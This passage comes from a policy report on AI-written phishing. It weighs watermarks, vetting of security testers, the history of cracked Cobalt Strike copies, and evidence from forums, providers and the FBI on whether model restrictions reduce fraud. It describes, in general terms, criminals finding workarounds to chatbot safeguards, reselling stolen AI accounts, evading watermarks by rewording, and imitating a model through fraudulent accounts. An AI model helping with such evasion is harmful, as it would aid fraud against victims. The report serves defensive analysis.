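| Sam forwards it unchanged | Identifies the campaign and Sam's copy | Too short to detect | Exact match |
| A thief replaces the link | Gone | Too short to detect | Close match |
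| A thief rewords a quarter of it | Gone | Too short, and mostly gone even from a long email | Few or no matching phrases |
| A thief writes a similar email with an open-weight model | Never there | Usually absent | No record |

The last row describes the most serious weakness. Developers can train a watermark into an open-weight model, but nobody can make users download that model, and users who control the software can turn off any watermark it adds. Marks on the output of commercial models therefore don't help trace emails that criminals generate with models on their own computers.

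Fraudsters could also forge a mark. A European Commission (2026) study of ways to mark AI text counts how hard a mark is to learn and forge as part of its reliability. Forgery matters most when a mark grants a privilege, such as passing a mail filter, so the team should use a signature with a secret key for that purpose and never a watermark or a fixed header. A thief would gain little by forging the link code in a leaked simulation, because the link would still lead to the platform's harmless page.

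A security team can use signed messages and unique links now, at little cost, to keep criminals from exploiting its tests and to resolve false alarms quickly. When providers investigate a single email, logs are more useful than watermarks. Watermarks may help with large campaigns, where investigators can combine hundreds of different messages, provided that criminals haven't reworded them. Many criminals may not bother to reword messages while so few mail filters and banks can check for a mark, but rewording takes only a few seconds and will be worthwhile if detectors become common.

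## How well vetting buyers worked for earlier attack-simulation tools

Vetting customers is supposed to keep simulation material from reaching the wrong people, while links and logs help trace it after it has. Security companies have vetted buyers of realistic attack software for years, and the best-documented case is Cobalt Strike. Its sellers screened customers carefully, but criminals still got hold of it and used it in some of the worst attacks of the past decade.

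### How Cobalt Strike reached criminals

Cobalt Strike, which dates from 2012, lets testers imitate an intruder who is already inside a network. Its main component, Beacon, runs on a compromised computer and takes instructions from the tester's server. Criminals can use it just as effectively. Britain's National Crime Agency says they usually deliver it by spear phishing or spam, so it often starts running right after a victim clicks.

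Fortra, which owns the product, screens every order and trial request for signs of deception. It also considers the customer's location and whether they have a plausible use for the tool, and it checks export orders against US government lists of prohibited parties. Only approved applicants can download the software. The trial version is worse at evading defences, and the licensed version adds a customer identifier to the files it generates.

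These checks caught at least one impostor. Strategic Cyber, Cobalt Strike's previous owner, once received a trial request from someone claiming to be a detective in a small-town police department. The department and its email domain were real, but the company refused because it could not see why a small police force would need the tool. A few days later, an oddly written follow-up arrived from the same address under the name "Minolta Copier". The company concluded that someone had hacked the department's printer, and phoned the department to warn it. An automated check of the email domain would have let this applicant through.

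Screening buyers did not prevent piracy of the software. Recorded Future, a company that tracks hackers, reports that someone disabled the license controls on the downloadable trial and that unauthorized copies then appeared on dark web markets. The National Crime Agency dates the tool's popularity with criminals to the mid-2010s, so vetting kept it from them for a few years at most. The seller conceded in a statement (Cobalt Strike, 2021) that some misappropriation was inevitable.

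Criminals stole older versions of Cobalt Strike "in rare circumstances", according to a statement from Europol, the EU's police agency, in Fortra's *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike* (2024). But even rare thefts can supply many criminals, because they can copy one stolen version indefinitely. The legal product also came with free guides and videos, so criminals needed little skill or money to use their copies.

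In 2021, criminals used a cracked copy against Ireland's public health service. According to Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives*, they tricked an employee with a phishing email, moved through the network for weeks and took over more than 80% of the IT system. Over two years, hackers used cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices.

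### The court order and the police operation

On 31 March 2023, a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a security information-sharing group for health organizations, to disrupt the servers that criminals were using to run cracked copies of Fortra's Cobalt Strike. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links the ransomware groups that used these copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organizations in over 19 countries. The order let the three organizations notify internet companies and national response teams, which helped take the servers offline. Microsoft expected the criminals to try to resume their operations.

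Police in several countries had been working on the same problem since 2021. From 24 to 28 June 2024, the National Crime Agency led an operation against 690 internet addresses at 129 internet companies in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of the addresses (86%) were offline. The agency did not mention any arrests in its announcement.

### How Fortra measured the decline

In March 2025, Fortra announced that the number of unauthorized copies of Cobalt Strike "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% in two years, and that it had helped seize more than 200 domains. ITPro's *Cobalt Strike abusers have been dealt a hammer blow* adds that the 80% refers to copies observed daily. Fortra's announcement doesn't give the counts behind this percentage or the method for telling unauthorized copies from licensed ones.

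The daily basis matters because the number of copies running on a given day depends on two things:

> copies running = new copies started per day × average number of days each one runs

Suppose criminals start ten copies a day and each runs for an average of 50 days. About 500 are then running at any time. If faster takedowns cut the average to ten days, that number falls by 80%, to about 100, even though criminals are starting as many copies as before.

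Something like this probably explains part of Fortra's figure. The company says the average time from detecting an unauthorized server to taking it down is now less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. It doesn't give the earlier averages, so we can't tell how large the effect is. Faster takedowns are still useful, because the intruders in Ireland needed weeks to spread, and losing their server early might have stopped them.

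Some news reports described the 80% as a drop in malicious use, as in The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. But the number of servers doesn't measure use, because a server may control anywhere from zero to thousands of infected computers. Servers are also hard to count. In December 2025, the number of addresses running Cobalt Strike on one network jumped from 17 to 119 in a day and later reached 407. Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* concludes that this surge, which also involved a second network, probably came from three or four physical servers.

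An independent count suggests that Cobalt Strike was still the leading attack-simulation tool after the crackdown. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) found it on more than half of the servers linked to such tools in 2025, down from about two-thirds in 2024. The share fell partly because of a "slight decline" in detections of Cobalt Strike and partly because Recorded Future added other tools to the count. This doesn't contradict Fortra's figure, since most of the two years that figure covers came before 2025 and Recorded Future also counts legitimate users.

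Some criminals may also have switched tools. Bob Erdman, an associate vice president at Fortra, told ITPro that he expected more use of alternatives and a move to regions where takedowns are harder. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2025) recorded big increases in two free alternatives, Sliver and Havoc, in the first half of 2025.

An 80% fall is probably too large to be ordinary fluctuation. By comparison, the total number of servers controlling infected computers in Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* (2026) rose by about a quarter in each of two successive half-years and then fell by 30%. So the crackdown probably reduced the use of cracked copies, though nobody has shown that it reduced attacks by anything like 80%.

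### Phishing tools with and without vetting

Evilginx is a phishing tool that places a fake site between the victim and the real login page. It can capture a login even when the account has multi-factor authentication. Its developer, Kuba Gretzky, has offered a free version since 2017. In 2025 he launched Evilginx Pro, a paid version for security professionals he has vetted.

Attackers use the free version of Evilginx. In May 2025, Microsoft reported that a Russian espionage group it calls Void Blizzard was using the tool in a phishing campaign against more than 20 non-governmental organizations in Europe and the United States.

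Attackers also use GoPhish, the free simulation program. The security company Hunt.io found GoPhish in a survey of malicious servers at Russian hosting companies, according to VPNCentral's *1,250+ C2 servers mapped across Russian hosting providers in new Hunt.io analysis*. The survey is weak evidence of crime, because a GoPhish server looks much the same whether an employer or a thief runs it.

If criminals don't get hold of Evilginx Pro, vetting may be only part of the reason. A phisher who can download the free version has less reason to steal the paid one. Evilginx Pro is also new, and Cobalt Strike took a few years to become popular with criminals.

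Criminals may still seek out a restricted tool when free alternatives exist, as they did with Cobalt Strike. Metasploit, a free tool for testing computer systems, accounted for just over 10% of the servers in Recorded Future's count, far behind Cobalt Strike. Criminals evidently wanted the restricted product because it was easy to use, flexible and familiar. Other commercial tools have also leaked, and Recorded Future notes that copies of Brute Ratel C4 and of Venom Software's product have circulated on criminal forums.

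MDSec, a British security company, tries to avoid this with its attack tool, Nighthawk. It sets a high price and a minimum number of users, which MDSec says makes vetting easier because mostly serious, established teams enquire. It also doesn't let prospective customers run trials on their own computers, because it considers such trials one of the most likely sources of leaks. These precautions are sensible for software that anyone can copy, but a high price would be a poor way to vet customers for phishing simulations, because a school or small charity may have a good reason to test its staff.

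### What changes when the tool is a hosted model

A company that sells software for customers to run themselves has little control over it after delivery. According to Fortra's *License Authorization Files*, Cobalt Strike contacts the company only to update. Fortra therefore can't watch what a customer does with the tool or easily switch off a copy.

On 30 November 2026, Fortra took its download server offline after what it called an "AI-driven cybersecurity event". It then revoked every current license key and released a new version that rejects the old keys. But Harrison (2026), in *Cobalt Strike 4.13.1 and License Reissuance*, told customers that existing installations would keep working until their licenses expired. This let testers finish jobs without interruption, but it would also let anyone who had stolen a working copy keep using it.

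Fortra believes the incident did not affect customer information or the download packages. The company has not disclosed whether anyone obtained licensing material, or what part AI played (Martin, 2026, *Fortra revokes all Cobalt Strike licenses after ‘AI-driven’ security incident*). It also temporarily disabled services tied to three other products, including one that analyzes suspicious emails (Zorz, 2026, *Cobalt Strike licenses revoked by Fortra after security incident*).

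A provider that hosts an AI model on its own servers is in a much stronger position. Users send requests and get answers, but they never receive the model. If the provider discovers that an approved customer is a fraud, it can close the account and the next request will fail. The emails the model has already written are another matter:

| | Copied software | Hosted model | Email the model wrote |
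|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it after a leak | Anyone who gets a copy | Anyone who can log in to the account | Anyone who gets the text |
| Can the company see how people use it? | Usually not | Yes, if it keeps records | No |
| Can the company stop them? | Only with outside help, such as a takedown | Yes, by closing the account | No |
| What it is good for | Any number of targets | As many requests as the account allows | Mainly the person it describes, if it is personalized |

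The provider's position is better than the last column suggests. A finished email is as easy to copy as a cracked program, but it is much less useful to a thief. A thief can use a stolen copy of Cobalt Strike against any network, while an email about Sam's current project is useful only against Sam and perhaps a few colleagues, and only until the project ends. A generic payroll email stays useful for longer, but a thief can easily find one elsewhere. For phishing, continuing access to the model is therefore a more serious kind of diversion than a copied email.

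### Stolen and resold AI accounts

Criminals already trade in such access. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in a federal court in Virginia. The company said the group had used stolen customer credentials to get into AI services, including Microsoft's own, and had resold the access with instructions for making harmful content. Much of that content was sexual images, some of celebrities. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

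Better account security might have prevented this, but stricter vetting would not have, because the stolen credentials belonged to genuine customers. Verified-access programs now require hardware keys and short-lived credentials in response to this kind of theft.

Fraudsters can also open their own accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. Some of the traffic came through services that resell access. Although users can't download a hosted model, they can train another model to imitate it if they collect enough of its answers.

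The two cases show that people steal, fake and resell AI accounts on a large scale. Neither involved phishing or accounts in a verified-access program, and they don't show how often an approved security tester's account ends up with a criminal.

The damage from a stolen account depends on how much the thief can do before the provider notices. The Braunschweig experiment took about 45 seconds to produce each personalized email. At that speed, one account could produce 1,920 emails a day, or 5,760 in three days, and more if it ran several requests at once. A limit of 100 a day would reduce the three-day total to 300 and would hardly affect Sam's employer, which has 60 people in its accounts department. Fortra has no comparable way to limit the use of a cracked copy.

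### Whether vetting mainly burdens honest buyers

Honest buyers of Cobalt Strike have good reason to complain. They paid, explained why they wanted it and waited for approval, while criminals downloaded a cracked copy. Vetting also did little to help victims' security teams. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a company can have trouble telling a criminal's use of Cobalt Strike on its network from an approved test.

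One argument for vetting is that it lets authorities trace and prosecute criminals. Fortra knows who its customers are, marks the files their copies generate, and will hand over records in response to a valid legal demand. This should greatly help investigators if a customer misuses a licensed copy, and should discourage customers from passing copies on.

Vetting buyers helps much less when the criminal was never a customer. The 2023 lawsuit was against 16 unidentified defendants, including members of the Conti ransomware group, according to SecurityWeek. Years of vetting had not given Fortra their names. An identifier in a leaked copy might reveal which customer it came from, but that customer may be another victim.

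Restricting sales did help in another way, by giving Fortra a copyright claim against anyone running a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike, since only approved customers could legally have it. Microsoft and Fortra included copyright claims in their case. The developer of a free tool has no such claim against someone merely for using it. Investigators can still act against criminals who use free tools, but they need evidence of what each server is doing. Using these copyright claims effectively depended on cooperative courts and hosting companies. Erdman told Cybersecurity Dive that the domains Fortra and its partners seized were generally under US jurisdiction.

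Tracing should work better for a hosted model, because every request comes through an account with login and payment records. Those records may lead only to a company whose credentials someone stole. Even then, the provider can warn the company, close the account and see what the thief requested, none of which Fortra can do with a cracked copy.

Vetting also benefits honest users if it lets an AI provider loosen its safeguards for them. Buyers who passed the checks for Cobalt Strike got the same software that criminals already had, but a security team that passes an AI provider's checks may get help that the model would refuse a stranger, at least until criminals obtain a comparable model elsewhere.

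An impostor may have a genuine work address, as the case of the police department's hacked printer suggests. In the lighter check proposed earlier for phishing simulations, the provider should therefore also ask why the applicant needs personalized phishing emails.

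## Whether restricting AI models reduces what fraudsters can do

The checks described so far are worth the trouble only if the criminals who fail them steal less. A fraudster who can't get a phishing email from one model can try another, write the email himself or copy one that has worked before. The value of restricting phishing content therefore depends on how much fraud it prevents when criminals have these and other options.

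The evidence is indirect. Researchers have read what criminals write about AI on their forums, OpenAI has described accounts it banned, and the FBI has counted complaints that mention AI, but none of them compared fraud with and without restrictions on AI models.

### What a restriction has to achieve

A rough formula separates the things that people disagree about:

> frauds prevented = N × r × g × (1 − s)

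N is the number of successful frauds in which criminals would use the provider's model if it refused nothing, and r is the share of those criminals whom the restriction stops. The share of their success that depends on having some AI model is g, and s is the share of that gain they recover by switching to another model. The last two factors, g and (1 − s), make up the uplift.

If N is 1,000, r is 0.5, g is 0.3 and s is 0.8, the restriction prevents 30 frauds. If other models were much worse and criminals recovered only 20% of the gain (s = 0.2), it would prevent 120. If s were still 0.8 but AI text hardly mattered (g = 0.05), it would prevent five. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a restriction can block half of the criminals who ask and still prevent very little fraud.

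The factors are also linked. Someone who can't get around a refusal probably can't set up an open-weight model either, so the people a restriction stops may have a lower s than criminals in general.

The effect of refusing by default should be assessed separately from the effect of verified access. In a hypothetical case, criminals commit 1,000 frauds when a model helps everyone and 970 when it refuses everyone. If the provider then gives approved testers access, a few fraudsters pass the checks or steal an account, and the total rises to 972. This arrangement prevents 28 frauds compared with helping everyone, but adds two compared with refusing everyone.

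Verified access therefore doesn't prevent fraud by itself. It is meant to restore the help that honest testers lose to refusals, though some of that access will be diverted to fraudsters. It could reduce fraud indirectly if the provider makes its default stricter because honest testers have another way to get help.

### What criminals say about AI on open forums

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 threads that contained AI-related keywords and began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. The keywords included "model" and "prompt", so many of these threads have little to do with AI.

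The researchers read about 3,200 threads closely. They chose 600 at random, and a language model identified the rest as discussions of AI-assisted coding or hacking. They later extended the data to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and read 575 more.

Hughes and colleagues found a lot of excitement about "dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise to criminals as having no safeguards, but hardly anyone who described using one successfully. Most people were asking for free access, speculating about the future or complaining that the code didn't work. The apparent developers of one well-known product shut it down and admitted it was only an unrestricted chatbot, which anyone could match with mainstream tools. Hughes and colleagues also cite a study by Dupont and colleagues of 160 threads, which found very little successful use of such products.

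Forum users then became more interested in getting around the safeguards of mainstream models. From late 2024, they complained that workarounds were hard to find and usually lasted a week at most. Some turned to open-weight models on their own computers, where nobody can patch a workaround, but found them slower and much less capable. In 2026 the workarounds became more elaborate, which the researchers take as a sign that the companies' countermeasures worked fairly well.

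Beginners gained little from AI even when they had it. Forum users who could already program said it saved them time, while beginners got code they couldn't fix. Most beginners could get what they needed from ready-made scripts anyway.

The main uses were fraud and other ways of making easy money. People generated blogs to earn advertising revenue, wrote e-books that might bring in a few hundred dollars a week, and ran romance scams with synthetic voices and pictures. These schemes earn little per attempt, so they depend on volume, which AI makes easier to achieve. But volume also reduces returns. Some scammers complained that victims had grown warier and that lonely people were talking to AI companions instead.

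Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards are useful even when people can get around them, because doing so takes effort and time. This is the best evidence for restriction, but it has two weaknesses when applied to phishing.

The researchers don't report how many of the refused requests were for phishing emails. In the Reuters test described earlier, several chatbots wrote such emails for reporters who merely claimed a good purpose. Chatbots may therefore refuse phishers much less often than people who ask for malware, which would give phishers less reason to complain on a forum.

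The researchers themselves stress the other weakness. Anyone can join these forums, so studying them reveals little about closed groups and larger criminal organizations. Forum posts about AI in corporate fraud mostly discussed news stories, and the researchers suspect that the real activity is in more professional operations. Those operations may also cause most of the losses.

### AI in the stages of a fraud

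In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) looked for mentions of AI at each stage of a fraud. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments written between February 2018 and January 2026 in nine communities on Dread, a large dark web forum. They assigned each community to one of six stages and searched for 32 AI-related expressions, such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake".

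| Stage | Posts and comments | Mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical tools | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Stolen data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud techniques | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| False identities | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Cashing out | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

Sundriyal and colleagues found that mentions of AI rose about twentyfold after ChatGPT's release, from 1.4 to 29.1 a month. Most were in places where people share knowledge, and the first mention in the execution stage came 18 months after the release. They conclude that they have no evidence that AI has substantially changed the later, operational stages.

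The gap between 682 mentions and three is partly due to the small size of the execution community. If people in the last two stages had mentioned AI as often as people discussing data, techniques and identities did, there would have been about 25 mentions instead of eight, so a real difference remains after allowing for size. The rate of mentions doesn't fall steadily from early stages to late ones, since AI came up slightly more often in discussions of false identities than in discussions of fraud techniques. The clearest finding is that one hacking community talks about AI far more than everybody else.

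The stages also fit phishing badly. The "execution" stage consists of a single community about banks, where people discuss topics such as how banks detect fraud. Someone who wanted help with a phishing email would more likely ask in the fraud or hacking communities, which count as earlier stages. The near absence of AI discussion in the bank community is therefore weak evidence about who uses AI to write phishing emails.

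### Why talk is a poor measure of use

A post that calls ChatGPT useless counts as a mention of AI. A thief who uses it every day but never mentions it isn't counted, and neither is one who writes only that "AI" helped him, because the list of expressions doesn't include that word on its own. People tend to discuss a tool while it is new or causing trouble, and may rarely mention it once it works.

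Criminals who find a profitable method also have a reason to keep quiet, since competitors would copy it. But Hughes and colleagues reasonably argue that people on these forums also make money by selling guides and services, so a method that worked well should eventually have produced a market for those. They found almost no such market for AI tools that automate the running of a criminal business.

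That reply is stronger for complicated tools than for emails, because a tool can lack a market either because it is useless or because it is too easy to get. Nobody needs to buy a guide to asking a chatbot for a polite message about payroll. Hughes and colleagues saw this happen with another kind of tool. When forum members asked for bots that behave like humans on websites, others generally told them to use the AI companies' own products.

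Both forum studies also describe criminals who already face safeguards. If few of them use AI successfully, the safeguards may be working, or AI may not help them much even without safeguards. The posts are consistent with both explanations. Sundriyal and colleagues acknowledge that they similarly can't tell whether AI has reached its limit in the later stages, hasn't spread there yet, or is something operators prefer not to discuss in a semi-public place.

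### What providers learn from the accounts they ban

Providers can see what criminals ask their models to do. OpenAI's most recent scam case, from the end of July 2026, concerned a network in Poipet, a Cambodian border town. According to IT之家's *ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (2026), a Chinese news report, the network's members used ChatGPT to invent identities, translate messages to victims and write advertising for fake investments in cryptocurrency or gold. They also used it to draft internal notices and translate conversations among staff. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI banned accounts and blocked new registrations.

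The original tip came from WhatsApp, so OpenAI's own monitoring may not have noticed the network first. OpenAI doesn't know how much money the victims lost, though some of the scammers mentioned losses of thousands of dollars in their chats.

Earlier cases are similar. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers typed some requests to ChatGPT by hand and left other work to an automated chatbot. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, translation and impersonation. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes suspected Chinese state hackers who wanted ChatGPT's help with phishing. At least one registered for ChatGPT with an email address reportedly also used to send phishing messages.

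These reports are good evidence that criminals find commercial models useful enough to risk detection. They also show that some serious criminals have not moved to open-weight models. However, they cover only the people OpenAI caught, and banning an account doesn't show that its owner stopped. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that such groups combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and may use different models for different parts of the work. A group that already uses two models can probably continue if it loses access to one.

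It is also hard to tell from such cases how much the criminals gained. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that one Cambodian network was trying to make its existing work more efficient and error-free, which suggests a modest improvement. We learn no more about losses from Anthropic's bans of phishing scammers, mentioned earlier, than from OpenAI's bans. Anthropic reported in 2025 that spies had used its coding tool to automate attacks, but Hughes and colleagues note that critics pointed to a high failure rate.

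OpenAI has also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than criminals use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. OpenAI probably misses more of the criminal use, because scammers have a reason to hide their purpose and people checking a message do not. The ratio also doesn't reflect how many people each use affects. One request from a scammer can produce a script for hundreds of victims, while one question from a worried reader usually protects one person.

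### What victims report to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received about a million complaints in 2025. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) labels 22,364 of them "AI related", with losses of $893 million. Investment scams account for 71% of those losses.

| Type of crime | Complaints | AI-related complaints | Losses | AI-related losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 (0.4%) | $216 million | $10.3 million (4.8%) |
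| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 (0.5%) | $3.05 billion | $30.3 million (1.0%) |
| Romance and confidence scams | 23,159 | 626 (2.7%) | $929 million | $19.0 million (2.0%) |
| Investment scams | 72,984 | 4,356 (6.0%) | $8.65 billion | $632 million (7.3%) |
| All crimes | 1,008,597 | 22,364 (2.2%) | $20.9 billion | $893 million (4.3%) |

In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payment. The fraud often begins with the kind of message that security teams simulate. It causes about 14 times the losses that the FBI records in its phishing category.

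The AI figures measure what victims noticed or suspected. Sam would be unable to tell whether a model had written the fake payroll email, so most AI-written phishing is probably never reported as AI-written. Some victims may also blame AI for an ordinary scam. The totals are therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the harm AI causes, and the 0.4% for phishing is especially unreliable.

The FBI argues that many victims don't realize AI was involved, citing the gap between AI-related investment losses of $632 million and total investment losses of more than $8 billion. This is plausible, but the gap doesn't demonstrate it, because it would be the same if most investment scammers didn't use AI.

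The figures also don't show a trend. The FBI didn't record the label in 2023 or 2024, so there is no earlier total to compare. People file complaints only after a fraud has been attempted or has succeeded, so the data don't include frauds that a model's refusal prevented.

### The case that friction works

People who favor restriction don't have to show that it stops every criminal. Small costs can ruin a scheme that earns little, and many schemes on the forums earn very little. Hughes and colleagues compare safeguards to earlier "whack-a-mole" campaigns against cybercrime. Those campaigns looked futile because offenders kept coming back, but they still made crime more expensive and harder to expand.

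Estimates by Heiding and colleagues suggest that the cost of getting around a model's safeguards would matter mainly to criminals who send few emails. At the Braunschweig click rate, the estimates imply a profit of about 24 cents per personalized email. Heiding and colleagues value a minute of work at about five cents. Suppose that finding a workaround takes ten hours, or $30, and that it stops working after a week. A criminal who sends 100 emails that week would pay an extra 30 cents for each and lose money, while one who sends 10,000 would pay an extra 0.3 cents for each and keep nearly all of the profit.

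By this reasoning, friction mostly removes small operators. That fits the forum evidence, where amateurs make most of the complaints. Hughes and colleagues still recommend that companies keep improving safeguards, though they accept that these can't deter motivated attackers.

The market for restricted material is further evidence that safeguards have some effect. The researchers found people selling AI-made nude images of real women for a dollar each, or less in bulk. This is serious abuse, and the trade shows that the safeguards didn't prevent it. But customers would be unlikely to pay if any chatbot made the pictures for free. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking these prices, since a rising price would mean that the safeguards were getting harder to beat.

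### The case that open-weight models are enough

The opposing argument is that criminals can avoid commercial models. The researchers in Braunschweig did so when they produced their personalized emails, so no provider could have stopped them by refusing.

Forum users' complaints about open-weight models don't refute this. Many of these users wanted help with code, which is harder to get right than a short email. A model that writes malware badly can still write a good phishing email to an accountant about an unpaid invoice.

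Computer security researchers ran the Braunschweig experiment, however, so it shows what skilled people can do but does not measure how many fraudsters do it. The scam networks that OpenAI banned could have used open-weight models but evidently preferred ChatGPT for at least part of their work.

One skilled person could set up a model and sell access to fraudsters who lack the skill to do so. Hughes and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Lin and colleagues examined 212 criminal AI services and used some of them to generate phishing emails and websites. All 212 relied on eight underlying services. In principle, a provider whose model is among those eight has some influence even over criminals who never open an account with it. Providers have no such influence if the sellers run open-weight models themselves.

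Moving criminals off commercial models can also make them harder to observe. Providers can monitor their own models, and Hughes and colleagues point out that police could use chatbots to observe offenders. In the Poipet case, the accounts contained material about human trafficking and forced criminality as well as fraud. A gang that runs a model on its own computers leaves no such record with a provider. A provider that detects an organized group may therefore do more good by working with the police before it closes the accounts.

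### The case that text is not the bottleneck

A third view is that the difficulty of writing messages never held fraudsters back, and the Braunschweig results are consistent with this for generic phishing. Hughes and colleagues think the harder parts of cybercrime are administration, dealing with customers and turning the proceeds into usable money.

The Dread data offer some support. Posts about cashing out attracted more comments than posts about any other stage, with a median of four compared with two for execution. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest that people may be asking for help because laundering is difficult and every case is different, but they also mention other explanations, such as a habit of replying to each other in a small community.

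If cashing out is the limit, better emails may add nothing:

> successful frauds = the smaller of (victims who pay, payments the gang can cash out)

Suppose a gang persuades 50 victims a week to pay but has enough bank accounts to receive only 20 payments. If an AI model doubles the number of victims to 100, the gang still receives 20 payments, and taking the model away would not reduce that number. If the gang could handle 200 payments, the model would double its income, and restricting the model could halve that income.

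This view is convincing for generic phishing but much less so for long conversations. In the scam operation that Gressel and colleagues described, most of the staff spent their days writing messages to victims, so writing was most of the labor. Personalized phishing falls in between, because AI raises the click rate but the fraudster still has to turn a click into a theft.

### How all three can be right

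The three arguments are about different parts of the formula. Friction concerns r, the share of criminals a restriction stops. The argument about open-weight models concerns s, the gain that criminals recover elsewhere, and the argument about bottlenecks concerns g, the difference AI makes at all. Each can be correct for some criminals and wrong for others:

| Criminal | What happens after a refusal | Likely effect on fraud |
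|---|---|---|
| Beginner who wants one generic email | Copies an old one | Almost none |
| Beginner who wants thousands of personalized emails | Has to find a workaround or learn to run a model | Probably the largest |
| Group with a skilled technician | Sets up an open-weight model | A delay, then little |
| Romance scam operation that is short of staff | Tries other models or recruits more people | Some, if the alternatives are worse or cost more |
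| Group that is short of ways to cash out | Finds fewer victims but still has too many to cash out | None |

Nobody has good data on how much fraud each row accounts for. If beginners with large ambitions cause a tenth of phishing losses, restrictions that stopped all of them would reduce losses by at most a tenth.

The table helps in deciding what to restrict. It supports the limit on bulk personalization proposed earlier, which affects the people friction is most likely to stop. Long conversations with victims deserve at least as much attention, because organized groups still use commercial models to conduct them.

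The answers will also change with the technology. Better open-weight models will raise s, especially if they become easy for beginners to install. Hughes and colleagues' main finding about 2026 is that criminals widely adopted Claude for ordinary programming, much as legitimate software companies did. The people who most wanted a commercial model were therefore those who needed a high-quality one, and writing a short phishing email doesn't require that quality.

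### How to measure the effect of verified access

The forum studies, OpenAI's reports and the FBI's figures don't measure how verified-access programs affect crime. They don't distinguish approved users from anyone else, and comparing crime totals before and after a program starts would not help much. If a program eliminated a fifth of the AI-related phishing complaints in the FBI's 2025 data, the total number of phishing complaints would fall by less than 0.1%. That drop would be too small to notice among changes as large as the one for people aged 60 and over, whose phishing complaints more than doubled from 23,252 in 2024 to 48,064 in 2025.

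Hughes and colleagues mention a study that compared the periods before and after ChatGPT's release. Reports of cryptocurrency scams and of abusive internet addresses increased after the release. But many other things changed over the same period, and without a comparison group, the researchers couldn't tell how much of the increase was due to AI.

A provider could do better by introducing a new restriction gradually. Suppose it decides to stop writing personalized phishing emails for unverified users and applies the rule to one language at a time, in random order. Mail companies count the personalized phishing that reaches their users in each language. If the count falls from 1,000 to 950 a week in the restricted languages and rises from 1,000 to 1,050 in the others, the estimated effect is:

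> (950 − 1,000) − (1,050 − 1,000) = −100

That would be a reduction of about a tenth. The mail companies would have to count all personalized phishing, whichever model wrote it, or they would mistake criminals switching models for a drop in phishing. Some criminals would also have the model write in an unrestricted language and translate the result, so the experiment would probably understate the effect of a rule that covered every language.

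This design tests default refusals. To test verified access, the provider could admit qualified applicants in random order. With 2,000 applicants, for example, it could admit half in January and the rest in July. In the meantime, banks and mail companies would send the provider phishing emails from confirmed frauds, and independent researchers would search both groups' logs for matching text. If they found matches for six of the admitted accounts and one of the waiting accounts, the program would appear to add five cases per 1,000 members. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance, so the study would need many more members or have to run for several years. The search would also miss emails that criminals had reworded.

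Such a trial would show how much misuse a program adds compared with refusing everyone, but not how much crime the identity check prevents compared with helping everyone. Measuring that directly would require giving randomly chosen strangers the same access without checking them, which would mean knowingly helping some thieves steal from people.

A safer method is to compare prices. Criminals already resell AI accounts on the forums, so researchers could compare the prices of ordinary accounts and accounts with verified access. If an ordinary account cost $20 and a verified one $500, criminals would evidently value the looser safeguards highly and have no cheap substitute. If the two cost the same, the extra access would probably be worth little to them. Researchers would have to confirm that the accounts were real, because Hughes and colleagues noticed a growing number of scammers in 2026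 selling access to Claude that they didn't have.
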